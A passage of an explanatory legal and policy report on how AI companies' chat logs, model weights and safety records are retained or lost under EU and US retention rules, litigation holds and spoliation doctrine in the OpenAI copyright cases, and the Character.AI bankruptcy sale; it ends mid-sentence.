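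A retention order cannot bring back what a company has already deleted. If a company deletes API traffic after 30 days, the Office has to learn of a problem within that time or find the text elsewhere. A company that ignores the order risks a fine, but ignoring a retention order is not on the regulation's list of conduct that can bring daily penalty payments. The Office can address an order only to an "operator", and the definition of that term lists providers, manufacturers, deployers, representatives, importers and distributors, but not liquidators.

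Copying records would be safer than relying on orders to the company, because a copy in Brussels would outlast the company. During an inspection, the Office's staff can copy records and, where necessary, seal them. However, they can enter only premises in the EU, and most leading developers are based in the United States. The Office may use what it collects only for the purposes of the act, so it could not simply pass the material on to a bereaved family or a historian.

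### The United States, South Korea and China

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must publish safety information, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They may redact trade secrets and security details, but must keep the unredacted information for five years. An investigator could use these records to see what the company withheld from the public, but the requirement covers only documents that the company published.

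SB 53 also requires companies to report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services. Larger companies must also send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months by default. The state's copies would survive a company's bankruptcy. They could also provide information about unreleased models, which the EU rules mostly don't cover, but the summaries would lack the detail found in logs.

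New York's RAISE Act originally had a stronger retention rule. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to keep their safety protocols and test records for as long as a model was deployed, plus five years. The test records had to be detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it much closer to SB 53.

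California's rules on automated employment decisions, in force since October 2025, come closer to preserving evidence of behavior. An employer that uses software to screen or rank people must keep the data for at least four years after the record is created or the personnel decision is made, whichever is later. The data include the system's inputs and outputs, and anything used to customize it for that employer. Because the employer holds the records, they can survive the failure of the company that sold the software.

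A federal statute can override state rules like these, but an executive order alone cannot. President Trump's order of December 2025, for example, directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires companies that offer "high-impact" AI, in areas such as healthcare and hiring, to keep documents showing what they did to make it safe and reliable. Like Article 18, this preserves the company's account of its precautions more than evidence of the system's behavior. China's rules focus more on logs. Its Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to keep network logs for at least six months. Since September 2025, AI services that give users AI-generated content without a visible label must also log who received it and keep that log for at least six months.

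### How the periods fit together

| Rule | Record | Period | Custodian | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 18 | Documents about a high-risk system | 10 years from market entry | Provider (in Germany, the liquidator if it closes) | Authorities |
| EU, Articles 19 and 26 | Automatic logs of a high-risk system | At least 6 months | Provider and deployer, each for the logs it controls | Authorities |
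| EU, Article 53 | Documents about a general-purpose model | None stated | Provider | AI Office, national authorities |
| EU, Code of Practice | Earlier versions of those documents | 10 years from market entry | Companies that signed | AI Office, national authorities |
| EU, Code of Practice | Information on serious incidents | At least 5 years | Companies that signed, for models with systemic risk | AI Office |
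| EU, Article 54 | Copy of the model documents | 10 years from market entry | Representative in the EU | AI Office, national authorities |
| EU, Article 75a | Whatever the AI Office orders | Set by the order | Company that receives the order | AI Office |
| California, SB 53 | Unredacted safety information | 5 years | Developer | Attorney general, when enforcing the law |
| California, employment rules | Data from automated employment decisions | At least 4 years | Employer | Civil Rights Department, when investigating |
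| China, Cybersecurity Law | Network logs | At least 6 months | Network operator | Authorities |

Suppose a German start-up begins selling a hiring tool in 2028. In March 2030 the tool rejects an applicant, and that summer the start-up closes. A year later, the applicant learns that the tool had been marking down people with gaps in their careers. Under the EU rules, the liquidator should still have the technical documents until 2038, and these may show that the start-up tested for this kind of bias. But the logs of the applicant's own case could have been deleted in September 2030, and without them it is hard to prove that the tool treated this person unfairly. An employer in California would have had to keep the data until at least March 2034.

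The applicant could complain to the German authority, which could ask the liquidator for the file. If the liquidator no longer had it, the authority could hardly punish the start-up, which would have no money and might no longer exist. In the cases the AI Office handles, its power to impose fines expires five years after an infringement ends, so it could find proof of a violation in a ten-year-old file and be unable to fine anyone.

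## Court orders and the duty to preserve evidence

A lawsuit can force a company to keep records that no retention law covers. In the United States, a company that expects a lawsuit must stop deleting anything likely to be relevant, which may include chats, old system prompts, staff messages and model weights. Judges developed this duty for paper files and email, and they now apply it to AI companies. The duty doesn't require a regulator to act first, but it arises only when someone is likely to sue.

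### How the duty works

The duty to preserve evidence can begin before anyone files a complaint. In Fujitsu v. Federal Express (2001), a federal appeals court held that a party must preserve evidence once it knows, or should know, that the evidence may be relevant to future litigation. A lawyer's letter is clear notice, and a serious accident alone may be enough to trigger the duty.

The company then needs to issue a litigation hold. Under Zubulake v. UBS Warburg (2003), a New York decision that litigants still cite, it must also suspend its routine deletion. An AI company must therefore tell its staff not to delete or alter their messages, and find and switch off the automatic jobs that erase logs for the data in question.

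If electronic records disappear anyway, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs what a federal court may do. The rule creates no duty of its own, as the Federal Judicial Center's *Amendments to the Federal Rules of Practice and Procedure* (2015) points out, and leaves the judge-made one in place. The court asks:

1. Did the party already have a duty to preserve the records when it lost them?
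2. Did it fail to take reasonable steps to keep them?
3. Are they gone for good? If a backup or somebody else's copy can replace them, the rule offers no remedy.
4. Did the loss hurt the other side's case? If so, the court may do what is necessary to repair the damage, such as barring the party from relying on the records that are left.
5. Did the party intend to deprive the other side of the records? Only then may the court presume that they were unfavorable, tell the jury to presume so, or decide the whole case against the party.

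The intent requirement dates from 2015. Until then, several federal appeals courts accepted that negligence could justify presuming that lost evidence was unfavorable to the party that lost it, according to *Rule 37(e)* (2015), an article in the legal journal Judicature. The drafters' note, which e-Discovery Team reproduces, explains that courts' differing standards had led litigants to spend too much on preservation. The rule was therefore partly an attempt to let companies keep less. An AI company whose 30-day deletion schedule kept running will usually escape the heaviest penalties, unless the other side can prove that the company left it running to destroy evidence.

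Suppose the heart patient's family hires a lawyer within two weeks of the chat, and the lawyer writes to the company and names the account. From then on, the company has to keep the chat, and probably that day's system prompt and the relevant test results too. If the chat expires anyway, the family can probably tell the jury about the deletion, but they would need to prove intent to have the jury presume that the chat was damning.

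### When destroying records is a crime

Deliberately destroying evidence can also be a federal crime under a statute that Congress passed in 2002, after the accounting firm Arthur Andersen shredded documents about its client Enron. Under the statute, which FindLaw publishes as *18 U.S.C. § 1519*, anyone who knowingly destroys, alters or conceals a record to obstruct a federal agency's investigation or a bankruptcy case faces up to 20 years in prison. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *19.4 Obstruction of Justice*, includes a "contemplated" investigation that has not yet started, and the statute treats bankruptcy cases the same way.

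Section 1519 is unusually relevant to a failing AI company because it explicitly covers bankruptcy and applies to individuals. An executive who deletes staff messages the night before the company files for bankruptcy risks prison, even if the company has no money left to pay a fine. But the prosecutor has to prove intent to obstruct beyond reasonable doubt. An engineer who destroys logs by canceling a storage account to save the company's remaining cash does not have that intent.

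Section 1519 does not mention private lawsuits, although other obstruction laws cover court proceedings. It would apply to someone who destroyed chats to defeat a family's claim only if that person also meant to obstruct an agency's investigation or a bankruptcy.

### The order to keep deleted chats

The copyright litigation against OpenAI in New York is probably the most thorough test so far of how these rules apply to AI records. The New York Times sued in December 2023, and other news publishers and groups of authors have related cases before the same judges. The publishers want ChatGPT's logs because these may show the model reproducing their articles. According to a July 2026 motion by the News Plaintiffs (2026), the Times reminded OpenAI in January 2024 to preserve such output, but the company continued to erase chats that users had deleted or chosen not to save.

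In January 2025, Ona Wang, the magistrate judge who handles disputes over evidence in the litigation, refused to make OpenAI keep everything. She asked whether it could separate or anonymize the chats that users wanted erased, but by May the company had not said whether it would. On May 13, *Order* (Wang, 2025) directed the company to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted" from then on, even if a user or a privacy law required deletion.

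The next day, OpenAI (2025) asked the judge to reconsider, objecting that the order overrode its legal and contractual commitments to hundreds of millions of people. It also argued that the deleted chats would add little to the tens of billions it still had.

In a second *Order* (2025), Wang questioned this argument's assumption that the deleted chats resembled the rest. She had earlier described a hypothetical user who uses ChatGPT to get around the Times's paywall, hears about the lawsuit and asks OpenAI to delete everything. If many users did this, a sample of the surviving chats would understate the copying. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June, calling this kind of reasoning a "permissible inference", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025).

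The same bias could distort inquiries unrelated to copyright. People probably delete their most painful or embarrassing conversations first, and investigators of emotional harm would most want to read those.

OpenAI said in June 2025 that the order did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or API customers with zero-retention contracts. Bloomberg Tax's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025) reports that Wang assured the company that the chats would not become public and that the order was "not forever".

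OpenAI's general duty to save chats under the preservation order lasted about four and a half months. The parties agreed to end it as of September 26, 2025, and the Southern District of New York approved the agreement in October in its *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI must keep what it had already set aside, except chats from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It must also keep saving chats from accounts linked to about 90 web domains that the publishers named, most of them apparently news sites. The agreement sets no end date for either duty and leaves OpenAI's obligations under Rule 37(e) unchanged.

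If the heart patient was an American who deleted the conversation in July 2025, OpenAI should still have it because of a newspaper's unrelated copyright claim. The conversation is probably gone if the patient deleted it that October.

### Twenty million chats

The publishers also had to get permission to read the chats. They say they first asked for 120 million, while OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* puts the Times's initial demand at 1.4 billion. They agreed to start with the 20 million OpenAI proposed, stripped of identifying details. OpenAI then refused to hand over the whole sample.

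On November 7, 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million anonymized ChatGPT conversations. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025) reported her view that the company had not explained how users' privacy was at risk. She refused to reconsider in December, and Stein affirmed her orders on January 5, 2026, according to MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026).

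Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) describes the safeguards that satisfied the court. The sample was a tiny part of the tens of billions of stored chats, OpenAI had removed identifying details, and a protective order restricted what the publishers could do with the material. Wang also reasoned that chats containing none of the publishers' text could still be relevant to OpenAI's defense that its copying was fair use.

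The first version OpenAI delivered contained 19 billion redactions, more than a thousand per chat, made with an AI tool. At a hearing on January 15, Wang called the data "unusable", and a week later OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions. Removing personal details can evidently make a log useless as evidence even if the file itself is kept.

In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, which predated its filter against reproducing protected text. She put off a decision on penalties, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

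The publishers asked for those penalties in a July motion. They allege that OpenAI deleted or compressed billions of chats after the Times sued, destroyed nearly all its API logs and kept deleting after the May 2025 order. They say about a tenth of the 20 million chats are substitutes for ones OpenAI had deleted or failed to process. They also accuse the company of telling the court it could not search its logs for their articles when it had already run such searches.

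The plaintiffs want the court to bar OpenAI from using the sample and to treat as proven that ChatGPT systematically reproduced their work. They rely partly on Rule 37(b), which lets a court punish a party for disobeying its orders without finding the intent required for the harshest measures in Rule 37(e). An explicit preservation order is therefore more useful to a plaintiff than the general duty to preserve evidence.

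OpenAI responded to the sanctions motion in August, saying the publishers were trying to "rewrite history" and avoid proving their case (MLex, 2026, *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’*). It called the conduct the publishers complain of routine in heavily contested litigation (Mealey's, 2026, *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion*). OpenAI also says it complied with the order to produce the 20 million chats, and accuses the Times of deleting evidence of its own use of OpenAI's models. The court does not appear to have ruled on the motion. In early November the publishers' case was awaiting a summary judgment ruling, which could decide some or all of it without a trial (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

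Even after three years, much of this evidence is still under OpenAI's control. The publishers' experts had to examine the training data on OpenAI's equipment, in a single room in San Francisco, and the chats came with controls that limit copying. In November 2024 the publishers complained that OpenAI's engineers had erased their programs and search results from one of the machines. OpenAI replied that a change the publishers had requested wiped a temporary drive, and that the publishers only needed to run the searches again. They could do that because OpenAI was still operating. If a smaller developer collapsed during such an inspection, the plaintiffs might have little beyond their notes.

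### The deleted book datasets

The authors' side of the litigation concerns training data that OpenAI destroyed before anyone sued. *Opinion & Order* (Stein, 2026) recounts that an employee downloaded pirated books from the website Library Genesis in 2018, and that OpenAI turned them into two datasets, Books1 and Books2, which it used to train GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. OpenAI deleted both datasets in mid-2022.

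OpenAI told the plaintiffs in March 2024 that it had deleted the datasets because they were no longer in use. In June 2025 it withdrew that explanation and claimed attorney-client privilege, which keeps legal advice confidential. OpenAI (2025) stressed that no model then available was trained on these books. The plaintiffs found the deletion suspicious because, according to Class Plaintiffs' *In Re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation Entry 996* (2025), these are the only training datasets OpenAI says it has ever deleted.

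In November 2025 Wang ruled that OpenAI had given up privilege over its discussions with its lawyers about the deletion by changing its account and by denying that it had infringed willfully. Stein overturned this in February 2026, so those discussions remain confidential. He also agreed with Wang that the authors needed more facts to show spoliation than OpenAI's deletion of the data amid "substantial legal uncertainty". His ruling was about privilege, so it may not settle whether the deletion was spoliation. But it suggests that a company can know its data is legally doubtful and still have no duty to keep it.

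OpenAI recovered versions of both datasets and gave them to the authors, who say they are incomplete. In July 2026 the authors were planning a separate motion over the lost data, and on September 4 they asked for summary judgment (Authors Guild, 2026).

Keeping a dataset of pirated works may increase a company's copyright liability, but deleting it may look like an attempt to hide something. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang rules v. OpenAI again, holding waived attorney-client privilege* (2025) notes that in another case, Judge William Alsup faulted Anthropic for keeping pirated books permanently after training.

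### Disappearing messages and saved chats

Many messaging apps now delete staff messages automatically. *From Signal to ChatGPT* (Stuhlmiller and Guarnera, 2026) discusses a Delaware case over the sale of the wrestling company WWE. After WWE's lawyers issued litigation holds, controlling shareholder Vince McMahon and others set the messaging app Signal to delete their messages within hours or days. The court found them reckless and presumed certain facts against them, which they could rebut only with clear and convincing evidence. Delaware's version of Rule 37(e) allows such penalties for recklessness, whereas the federal rule requires intent.

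Google faced a similar dispute in an antitrust case over its app store. The company's internal chats were automatically deleted after 24 hours unless employees changed a setting. In 2023 a federal judge found that Google had failed to take reasonable steps to preserve them, and jurors were allowed to infer that the missing chats would have hurt the company. Neither case was about AI, but the reasoning in both applies to any industry.

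Courts also treat employees' conversations with chatbots as evidence. In Fortis Advisors v. Krafton, which a Delaware court decided in March 2026, the head of Krafton, a games company, had asked ChatGPT how to avoid paying up to $250 million to a studio the company had bought. He deleted the logs, but a strategy document that ChatGPT had written survived. *AI in the Courtroom and the Boardroom* (Farber and Panitchpakdi, 2026) describes how the court quoted the document at length in ruling against Krafton. In United States v. Heppner, a federal court held that some of a criminal defendant's exchanges with an AI tool were not privileged.

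Lawyers have responded by telling businesses to include AI chats in their litigation holds, as in Faegre Drinker's *Your Next Litigation Hold Should Cover AI Chat Logs* (2026). These holds are meant to preserve evidence of what employees did, but they also preserve a copy of the model's replies outside the AI company.

### The EU's presumption of a defect

In most EU countries, claimants get much less access to an opponent's files than American discovery allows. The revised Product Liability Directive narrows the gap for injuries that products cause, including medically recognized psychological harm. It applies to products that go on the market after December 9, 2026, and counts software, including AI systems, as a product. Claimants do not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless.

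Under Article 9, a claimant who makes a plausible case can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence "at its disposal". The court must keep the order proportionate and protect trade secrets. If the defendant fails to disclose it, Article 10 requires the court to presume that the product was defective, though the defendant may try to prove otherwise. This presumption is easier to obtain than the one in Rule 37(e) because the claimant does not need to show that the defendant meant to hide anything.

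The directive requires a defendant to disclose only evidence "at its disposal". A developer that erased its logs on schedule no longer has them, and the directive contains no general duty to preserve evidence for a future claim. National courts will have to decide whether deleting the logs counts as failing to disclose them. The claimant may still be able to rely on Article 10, which also lets a court presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and a defect is at least likely.

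This question matters because a claim can arise up to ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years if the injury was slow to appear, while the AI Act lets companies delete a high-risk system's logs after six months. If the heart patient had used a chatbot released in 2027, the family might win compensation on a presumption alone. But neither the family nor anyone trying to stop the next model from giving the same advice would know why the chatbot gave it.

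### Where the duty runs out

The American duty rarely protects evidence of harm that nobody has noticed. If the heart patient's family doesn't suspect the chatbot until three years later, the company probably broke no rule by deleting the chat after 18 months. Researchers and historians may need the same records, but the company has no duty to keep them for that purpose.

The duty to preserve evidence falls mainly on the parties to an actual or expected lawsuit. A cloud host or business customer that holds useful logs can generally keep deleting them until it receives a subpoena, a formal demand for evidence. Plaintiffs therefore have to find out who has copies and contact each holder before the logs are deleted.

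A settlement can end a hold, because a company that expects no related claims has no more reason to keep the records. A settlement can also require the company to destroy them. In its 2025 settlement with authors, Anthropic agreed to destroy the pirated book files it had downloaded, subject to any other legal duty to preserve them. If OpenAI settled with the publishers, it would have a strong incentive to erase the chats from 2025, since it has fought throughout the case for the right to delete them.

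Penalties for spoliation work badly against a company with no money. A court can order it to pay the other side's costs, or even decide the case against it, but the winner then competes with other creditors for whatever is left. A bankruptcy filing also pauses most lawsuits against the company, so a long time may pass before the court considers the lost evidence.

Plaintiffs suing a bankrupt start-up sometimes also sue a wealthier company, such as an investor or the developer of the underlying model. If the start-up lost the logs, a court would not normally penalize a co-defendant that had no control over them. The plaintiffs would then have to prove their case against the co-defendant without the records that might have shown its part in the harm.

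## What bankruptcy does to an AI company's records

When an AI company runs out of money, its records usually come under the control of a bankruptcy court. US law has a detailed rule for a failed hospital's patient records but none for a failed AI developer's records. Chat logs and model weights therefore follow the general rules for company property. Congress designed those rules mainly to turn property into money for creditors, so records tend to survive if someone will buy them.

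The Delaware bankruptcy of Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, is a current test of these rules (case number 26-11603). The company filed on October 12, 2026, and reported losing $8 million to $9 million a month, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). It chose Chapter 11 of the Bankruptcy Code, which lets a company keep operating under court supervision while it reorganizes or sells its business. Under Chapter 7, the main alternative, the company normally stops operating and an outside trustee sells its remaining assets.

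### The records enter the estate

Under section 541 of the US Bankruptcy Code, filing for bankruptcy creates an estate made up of everything the company owns, wherever it is and whoever holds it, including model weights, chat logs and staff messages. The estate gets only the rights the company had, so if a contract makes a business customer the owner of its transcripts, the customer still owns them.

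In Chapter 7, the trustee takes over the records with the rest of the estate. Section 542(e) also lets the court order lawyers, accountants and other outsiders to hand over what they hold about the company's property or finances. In Chapter 11, the existing managers normally stay in charge. Character Technologies, which several states are investigating, therefore still has custody of the evidence. Its managers risk prison if they destroy records to obstruct the bankruptcy, but no independent party has taken over the servers.

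Records kept in rented storage are vulnerable in a bankruptcy. A cloud host generally can't cancel a contract just because the customer has gone bankrupt, or wipe the data to force payment of an old bill. But the host is entitled to payment for storage after the filing, and the estate can reject a contract it no longer wants. The Character.AI sale includes 58 contracts for servers and AI infrastructure. Records stored under a contract that no buyer takes over could disappear unless someone copies them first.

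### Private lawsuits pause and many government cases continue

Under section 362 of the Bankruptcy Code, most lawsuits against the company stop when it files for bankruptcy. The plaintiffs can no longer demand documents from it in those cases, although they can file claims against the estate. The company must still preserve evidence while the lawsuits are paused, because the plaintiffs' claims remain unresolved.

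Plaintiffs can also seek records through Bankruptcy Rule 2004, which lets anyone with a stake in the bankruptcy case ask the court to order documents or testimony about the company's conduct, property and finances. Courts read the rule broadly, but they often refuse to let a plaintiff use it to get around the limits on gathering evidence in a lawsuit that is already under way. Bankruptcy's pause on lawsuits against the company doesn't normally protect co-defendants. For example, a 2024 complaint against Character Technologies in Texas also named Google and the company's founders. If a defendant like that went bankrupt, the plaintiffs may be able to continue against the others and subpoena the bankrupt company as a witness.

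The pause does not cover criminal cases, or civil cases in which a government enforces laws such as those on safety and consumer protection. Governments can pursue these cases to judgment and obtain orders that change a company's conduct, but they can't collect money outside the bankruptcy process. Kentucky sued Character Technologies in January 2026, and Pennsylvania's State Board of Medicine filed a petition against it in May. Both cases could probably continue through a bankruptcy, so the two states would be better placed than private plaintiffs to demand that the company keep its records.

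Megan Garcia brought the best-known private case against Character.AI in 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. The case settled and ended in October 2026. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, points out that nobody has established whether the company still has the boy's chats in its datasets or trained its models on them. Now that the case is over, any duty to keep the material that could answer this depends on other cases.

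### What the auction put up for sale

Section 363 lets a bankrupt company sell property outside its ordinary business after notice and a hearing. The buyer usually takes the property "free and clear", so most old debts and claims stay with the estate. The Character.AI Team's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) says the company wanted to sell or license substantially everything it owned on these terms.

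Disney made the opening offer of $20 million for certain legal claims and a permanent, non-exclusive license to some of the company's technology. The license excludes the consumer app and users' chats, so Disney would have no record of what the chatbots said.

Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC made the opening bid for the rest, offering to pay $10 million and take on some debts. The company was formed in Delaware on November 13, one day before Character Technologies selected it. Character Technologies asked the court to keep the buyer's financial backer secret. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reported that the judge, Brendan Shannon, approved the bid only on condition that the backer be named, and that the backer was the investment firm Octave Advisors.

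According to Rijo's *Character.ai users' chats face a $10m sale to Smirks and Pangs* (2026), the scheduled assets on offer include all AI models and weights, users' account information and chats, advertising and analytics data, and records of users' consents, opt-outs and age checks. Hong's *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (2026) adds the internal risk scores that Character.AI assigned to users it had flagged. These scores could show which users the company thought were in danger, and when.

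The company also told the buyer that it had kept provenance records. According to the states' filings, which Jones cites, these records identify "in material respects" where each model's training data came from and which consents and policies applied to it. An investigator could use them to find out whether a model was trained on children's conversations.

At the December 1 auction, Smirks and Pangs won with a bid worth more than $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, and Disney won its license at the original price. Immersive Holdings LLC is the backup bidder for the platform. The Character.AI Team's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) lists the hearing for December 7 and 8 and the closing for about December 31. As of December 5, the court had not approved either sale.

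### No reported duty to keep the records

The contract transfers the chats, risk scores, models and provenance records to the buyer, Smirks and Pangs. No reported term of the sale requires the buyer to keep them for any period or gives investigators, plaintiffs or researchers access to them.

In the version of the agreement that the parties signed on November 16, Character Technologies makes promises about consent, age checks, minors and its dealings with the states. These promises expire at closing, according to Rijo (2026), *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*. The assurance about provenance records is probably one of them. If so, the buyer could find in January that half of those records were missing and would have no claim against anyone. An outside investigator would be worse off, because the staff who could explain the gaps may have left by then.

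The contract also sets conditions for the court's order. The order must allow the transfer of the chats "without requiring any further consent of any third parties". It must find that the buyer is not liable for "any user interactions" before the closing, and it must not impose obligations that the buyer has not accepted.

Shielding the buyer from liability may put the evidence at risk. If nobody can sue Smirks and Pangs over old conversations, it may have no duty to keep them until it receives a subpoena or court order. Character Technologies would still have that duty but would no longer run the servers.

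The company's statement describes the purchase of a working service whose users keep access to their characters and histories, so the buyer has a commercial reason to keep most of the chats for now. It has less reason to keep a model it has replaced, and no commercial reason to keep a risk score that might embarrass the service. The reported list of assets doesn't mention staff messages, which remain with the estate if they are not part of the sale.

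The same is true of the children's chats. About 21 million US accounts are involved, including more than 2.1 million registered to minors, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026). After the auction, the company announced that the buyer would not receive under-18 users' accounts or the associated data. It did not explain what would happen to them. These conversations are central to the allegations against the company, and they would stay with an estate that has no service to run and a strong incentive to cut costs. The chats of children who registered as adults would presumably go to the buyer with everyone else's.

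Judge Shannon could still address retention in his order. If he made the buyer maintain an archive, the buyer might refuse to close the deal. He could avoid this by requiring the seller to copy the records before closing and pay a third party to hold them under seal. The contract would have to let the seller keep copies, but the buyer would still receive everything it had paid for.

Suppose each of the 21 million accounts contained a million tokens of text, which is probably an overestimate. One compressed copy would then take up about 28 terabytes and cost roughly $3,400 to store for ten years at the prices used earlier. Security, legal advice and staff to handle requests would cost far more, but still little compared with a $24.7 million cash payment.

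### The privacy ombudsman

Section 363 has one special protection for consumer data, which applies if the company's privacy policy prohibited the transfer of personal information to outsiders on the day the company filed for bankruptcy. The company may then sell the information only in a way the policy allows or with the court's approval. The court can approve a sale only after an independent privacy ombudsman has had a chance to advise, and only if no one shows that the sale would break another law. A company can largely avoid this procedure by writing a policy that permits transfers in a bankruptcy.

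Character Technologies argued that its policy permitted the transfer. The anoni.net community's *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026) reports that the US Trustee, the Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcy cases, still asked for an ombudsman on October 27. Thirty-nine states and the District of Columbia supported the request. At a hearing on October 30, Shannon encouraged the appointment but did not require it.

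The court later ordered it, and on November 18 the US Trustee named Lucy Thomson, a data privacy expert. That was also the general deadline for objecting to the sale. *Keeping Kids Safe* (Nguyen, 2026) describes her remit as covering any sale involving accounts, chats, sensitive personal information or AI-related assets. Thomson had less than three weeks before the hearing to assess the data of 21 million accounts.

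Section 332 lets an ombudsman inform the court about the company's privacy policy, what consumers stand to gain or lose, and alternatives that would reduce the harm. It doesn't mention evidence, so an ombudsman could recommend deleting every sensitive chat and still be doing the job well. But the power to propose alternatives also lets the ombudsman recommend keeping those chats from the buyer and preserving them where only a court can grant access.

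The states' demands also focus on privacy and safety. In an October 14 notice, the coalition set nine conditions for any buyer, including effective age checks, the removal of characters that pose as therapists, doctors or lawyers, and a ban on using chats to train models beyond what users had agreed to (Rijo, *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats*, 2026). The template contract that the company filed three weeks later included none of these conditions (Rijo, *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, 2026).

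By late November, the coalition had grown to 42 attorneys general. They asked the court to reject the proposed terms or at least exclude children's conversations and other sensitive data from the sale. They also wanted models trained on such data excluded, citing cases in which regulators had ordered companies to destroy models. The company's promise not to transfer under-18 accounts meets part of this request. But whether anyone keeps the excluded data matters just as much to families and investigators.

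### 23andMe and the market for dead companies' data

The genetic testing company 23andMe went through a similar dispute in 2025. When it filed for Chapter 11 that March, it held genetic data on about 15 million customers. The court appointed an ombudsman, and more than two dozen states sued to stop a sale without customers' consent. In June, a judge approved a $305 million sale to TTAM Research Institute, a nonprofit led by 23andMe's co-founder Anne Wojcicki. TTAM promised to follow the existing privacy policy and to let customers delete their data.

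That case shows that a court can approve a sale with duties attached, at least when the buyer is willing. The duties mainly protected customers' control over their data, and about 1.9 million customers had asked 23andMe to delete theirs by June. Deleting genetic data does little damage to accountability, since a person's DNA is not evidence of what the company did. Deleting chatbot conversations would do more, because a chatbot's replies are such evidence. If 15% of Character.AI's users deleted their histories before a sale, investigators would lose a large part of the record, and the missing conversations would probably not be a random sample.

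Failed companies have also begun to sell their internal data. Spirit Airlines, a bankrupt US budget carrier, is an example from outside the AI industry. AI developers are natural buyers, because years of real emails, spreadsheets and decisions can help train agents for office work.

The market for training data gives trustees a reason to keep records they might once have thrown away. An AI company's staff messages might survive because a competitor wants to train on them. But the buyer doesn't need to know who wrote a message or when, and privacy law gives the seller good reason to remove those details. If the estate sold a redacted copy and then deleted the original, the surviving text would prove very little, as with OpenAI's over-redacted chats.

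### Records that nobody buys

A trustee can abandon property that is burdensome to the estate or has little value to it. Section 554 first requires notice and a chance for a hearing, and creditors normally have 14 days to object. Property that the company listed but nobody dealt with before the case closed also counts as abandoned, unless the court orders otherwise.

Abandoned property normally goes back to the company rather than being destroyed. But a company at the end of a bankruptcy may have no staff, office or bank account, so in practice the records stay on a rented server until the host deletes them for nonpayment. Trustees therefore often ask the court for permission to destroy old files. In Chapter 11, the plan that ends the case may grant that permission in advance.

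The records an investigator needs often have little commercial value. A trustee could probably sell the latest model and active users' chats, but may find no buyer for the old checkpoints, dated system prompts, failed safety tests and logs of a discontinued service that would explain a harm from three years earlier.

The Supreme Court limited trustees' power to abandon property in *Midlantic National Bank v. New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection* (1986), where a trustee had tried to abandon a site contaminated with toxic waste oil. The Court held, five to four, that a trustee may not abandon property in violation of a state law reasonably designed to protect public health or safety from identified hazards. A state could try to argue that its AI record-keeping law meets this test. That argument would be hard to win, because many courts have since limited the exception to imminent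 dangers, and missing logs are dangerous only indirectly.

### Examiners

In Chapter 11, an independent trustee or examiner can investigate the company before its records are dispersed. Section 1104 allows the court to replace the managers with a trustee for causes such as fraud or gross mismanagement. If the court does not, a creditor, another party in interest or the US Trustee can ask for an examiner, who investigates the company and files a report.

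A bankruptcy judge must order the appointment of an examiner if someone requests one and the company has more than $5 million in unsecured debts of fixed amount, not counting debts for goods, services or taxes, or debts to insiders. Many judges used to treat the appointment as optional even when these conditions were met. The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Delaware, rejected that view in January 2024 in the case of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that had collapsed amid fraud. The bankruptcy judge had refused to order an examiner partly because FTX's new management was already investigating. The appeals court held that the word "shall" in the statute made the appointment mandatory.

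The ruling binds Judge Shannon. It is less clear whether Character Technologies meets the $5 million threshold. Unpaid cloud bills would not count, because they are debts for services. An injured user's unresolved claim would not count either, because its amount isn't fixed, but an unpaid settlement might. Nobody appears to have asked for an examiner in this case yet. Even below the threshold, the court can appoint one if that serves the interests of creditors and other parties.

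An examiner could do much that an ombudsman can't. The statute lets an examiner investigate allegations of misconduct and mismanagement, which could include what managers knew about harmful replies. An examiner could also interview staff while they are still reachable, and the examiner's report normally becomes public.

The judge decides how far the examiner's investigation goes and can set a small budget and a short deadline. The estate pays for it, so creditors tend to resist. The examiner also has no duty to maintain an archive once the report is finished. A request made after a sale may come too late to be much use. If the Character.AI deal closes on December 31, the main records will belong to a buyer whose contract includes no reported promise to cooperate.

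### The rule for patient records

Congress dealt with a comparable problem in 2005, after failing hospitals and clinics had left patients' files behind. Section 351 of the code applies when a health care business goes bankrupt and the trustee lacks the money to store patient records as the law requires. The trustee must then take these steps:

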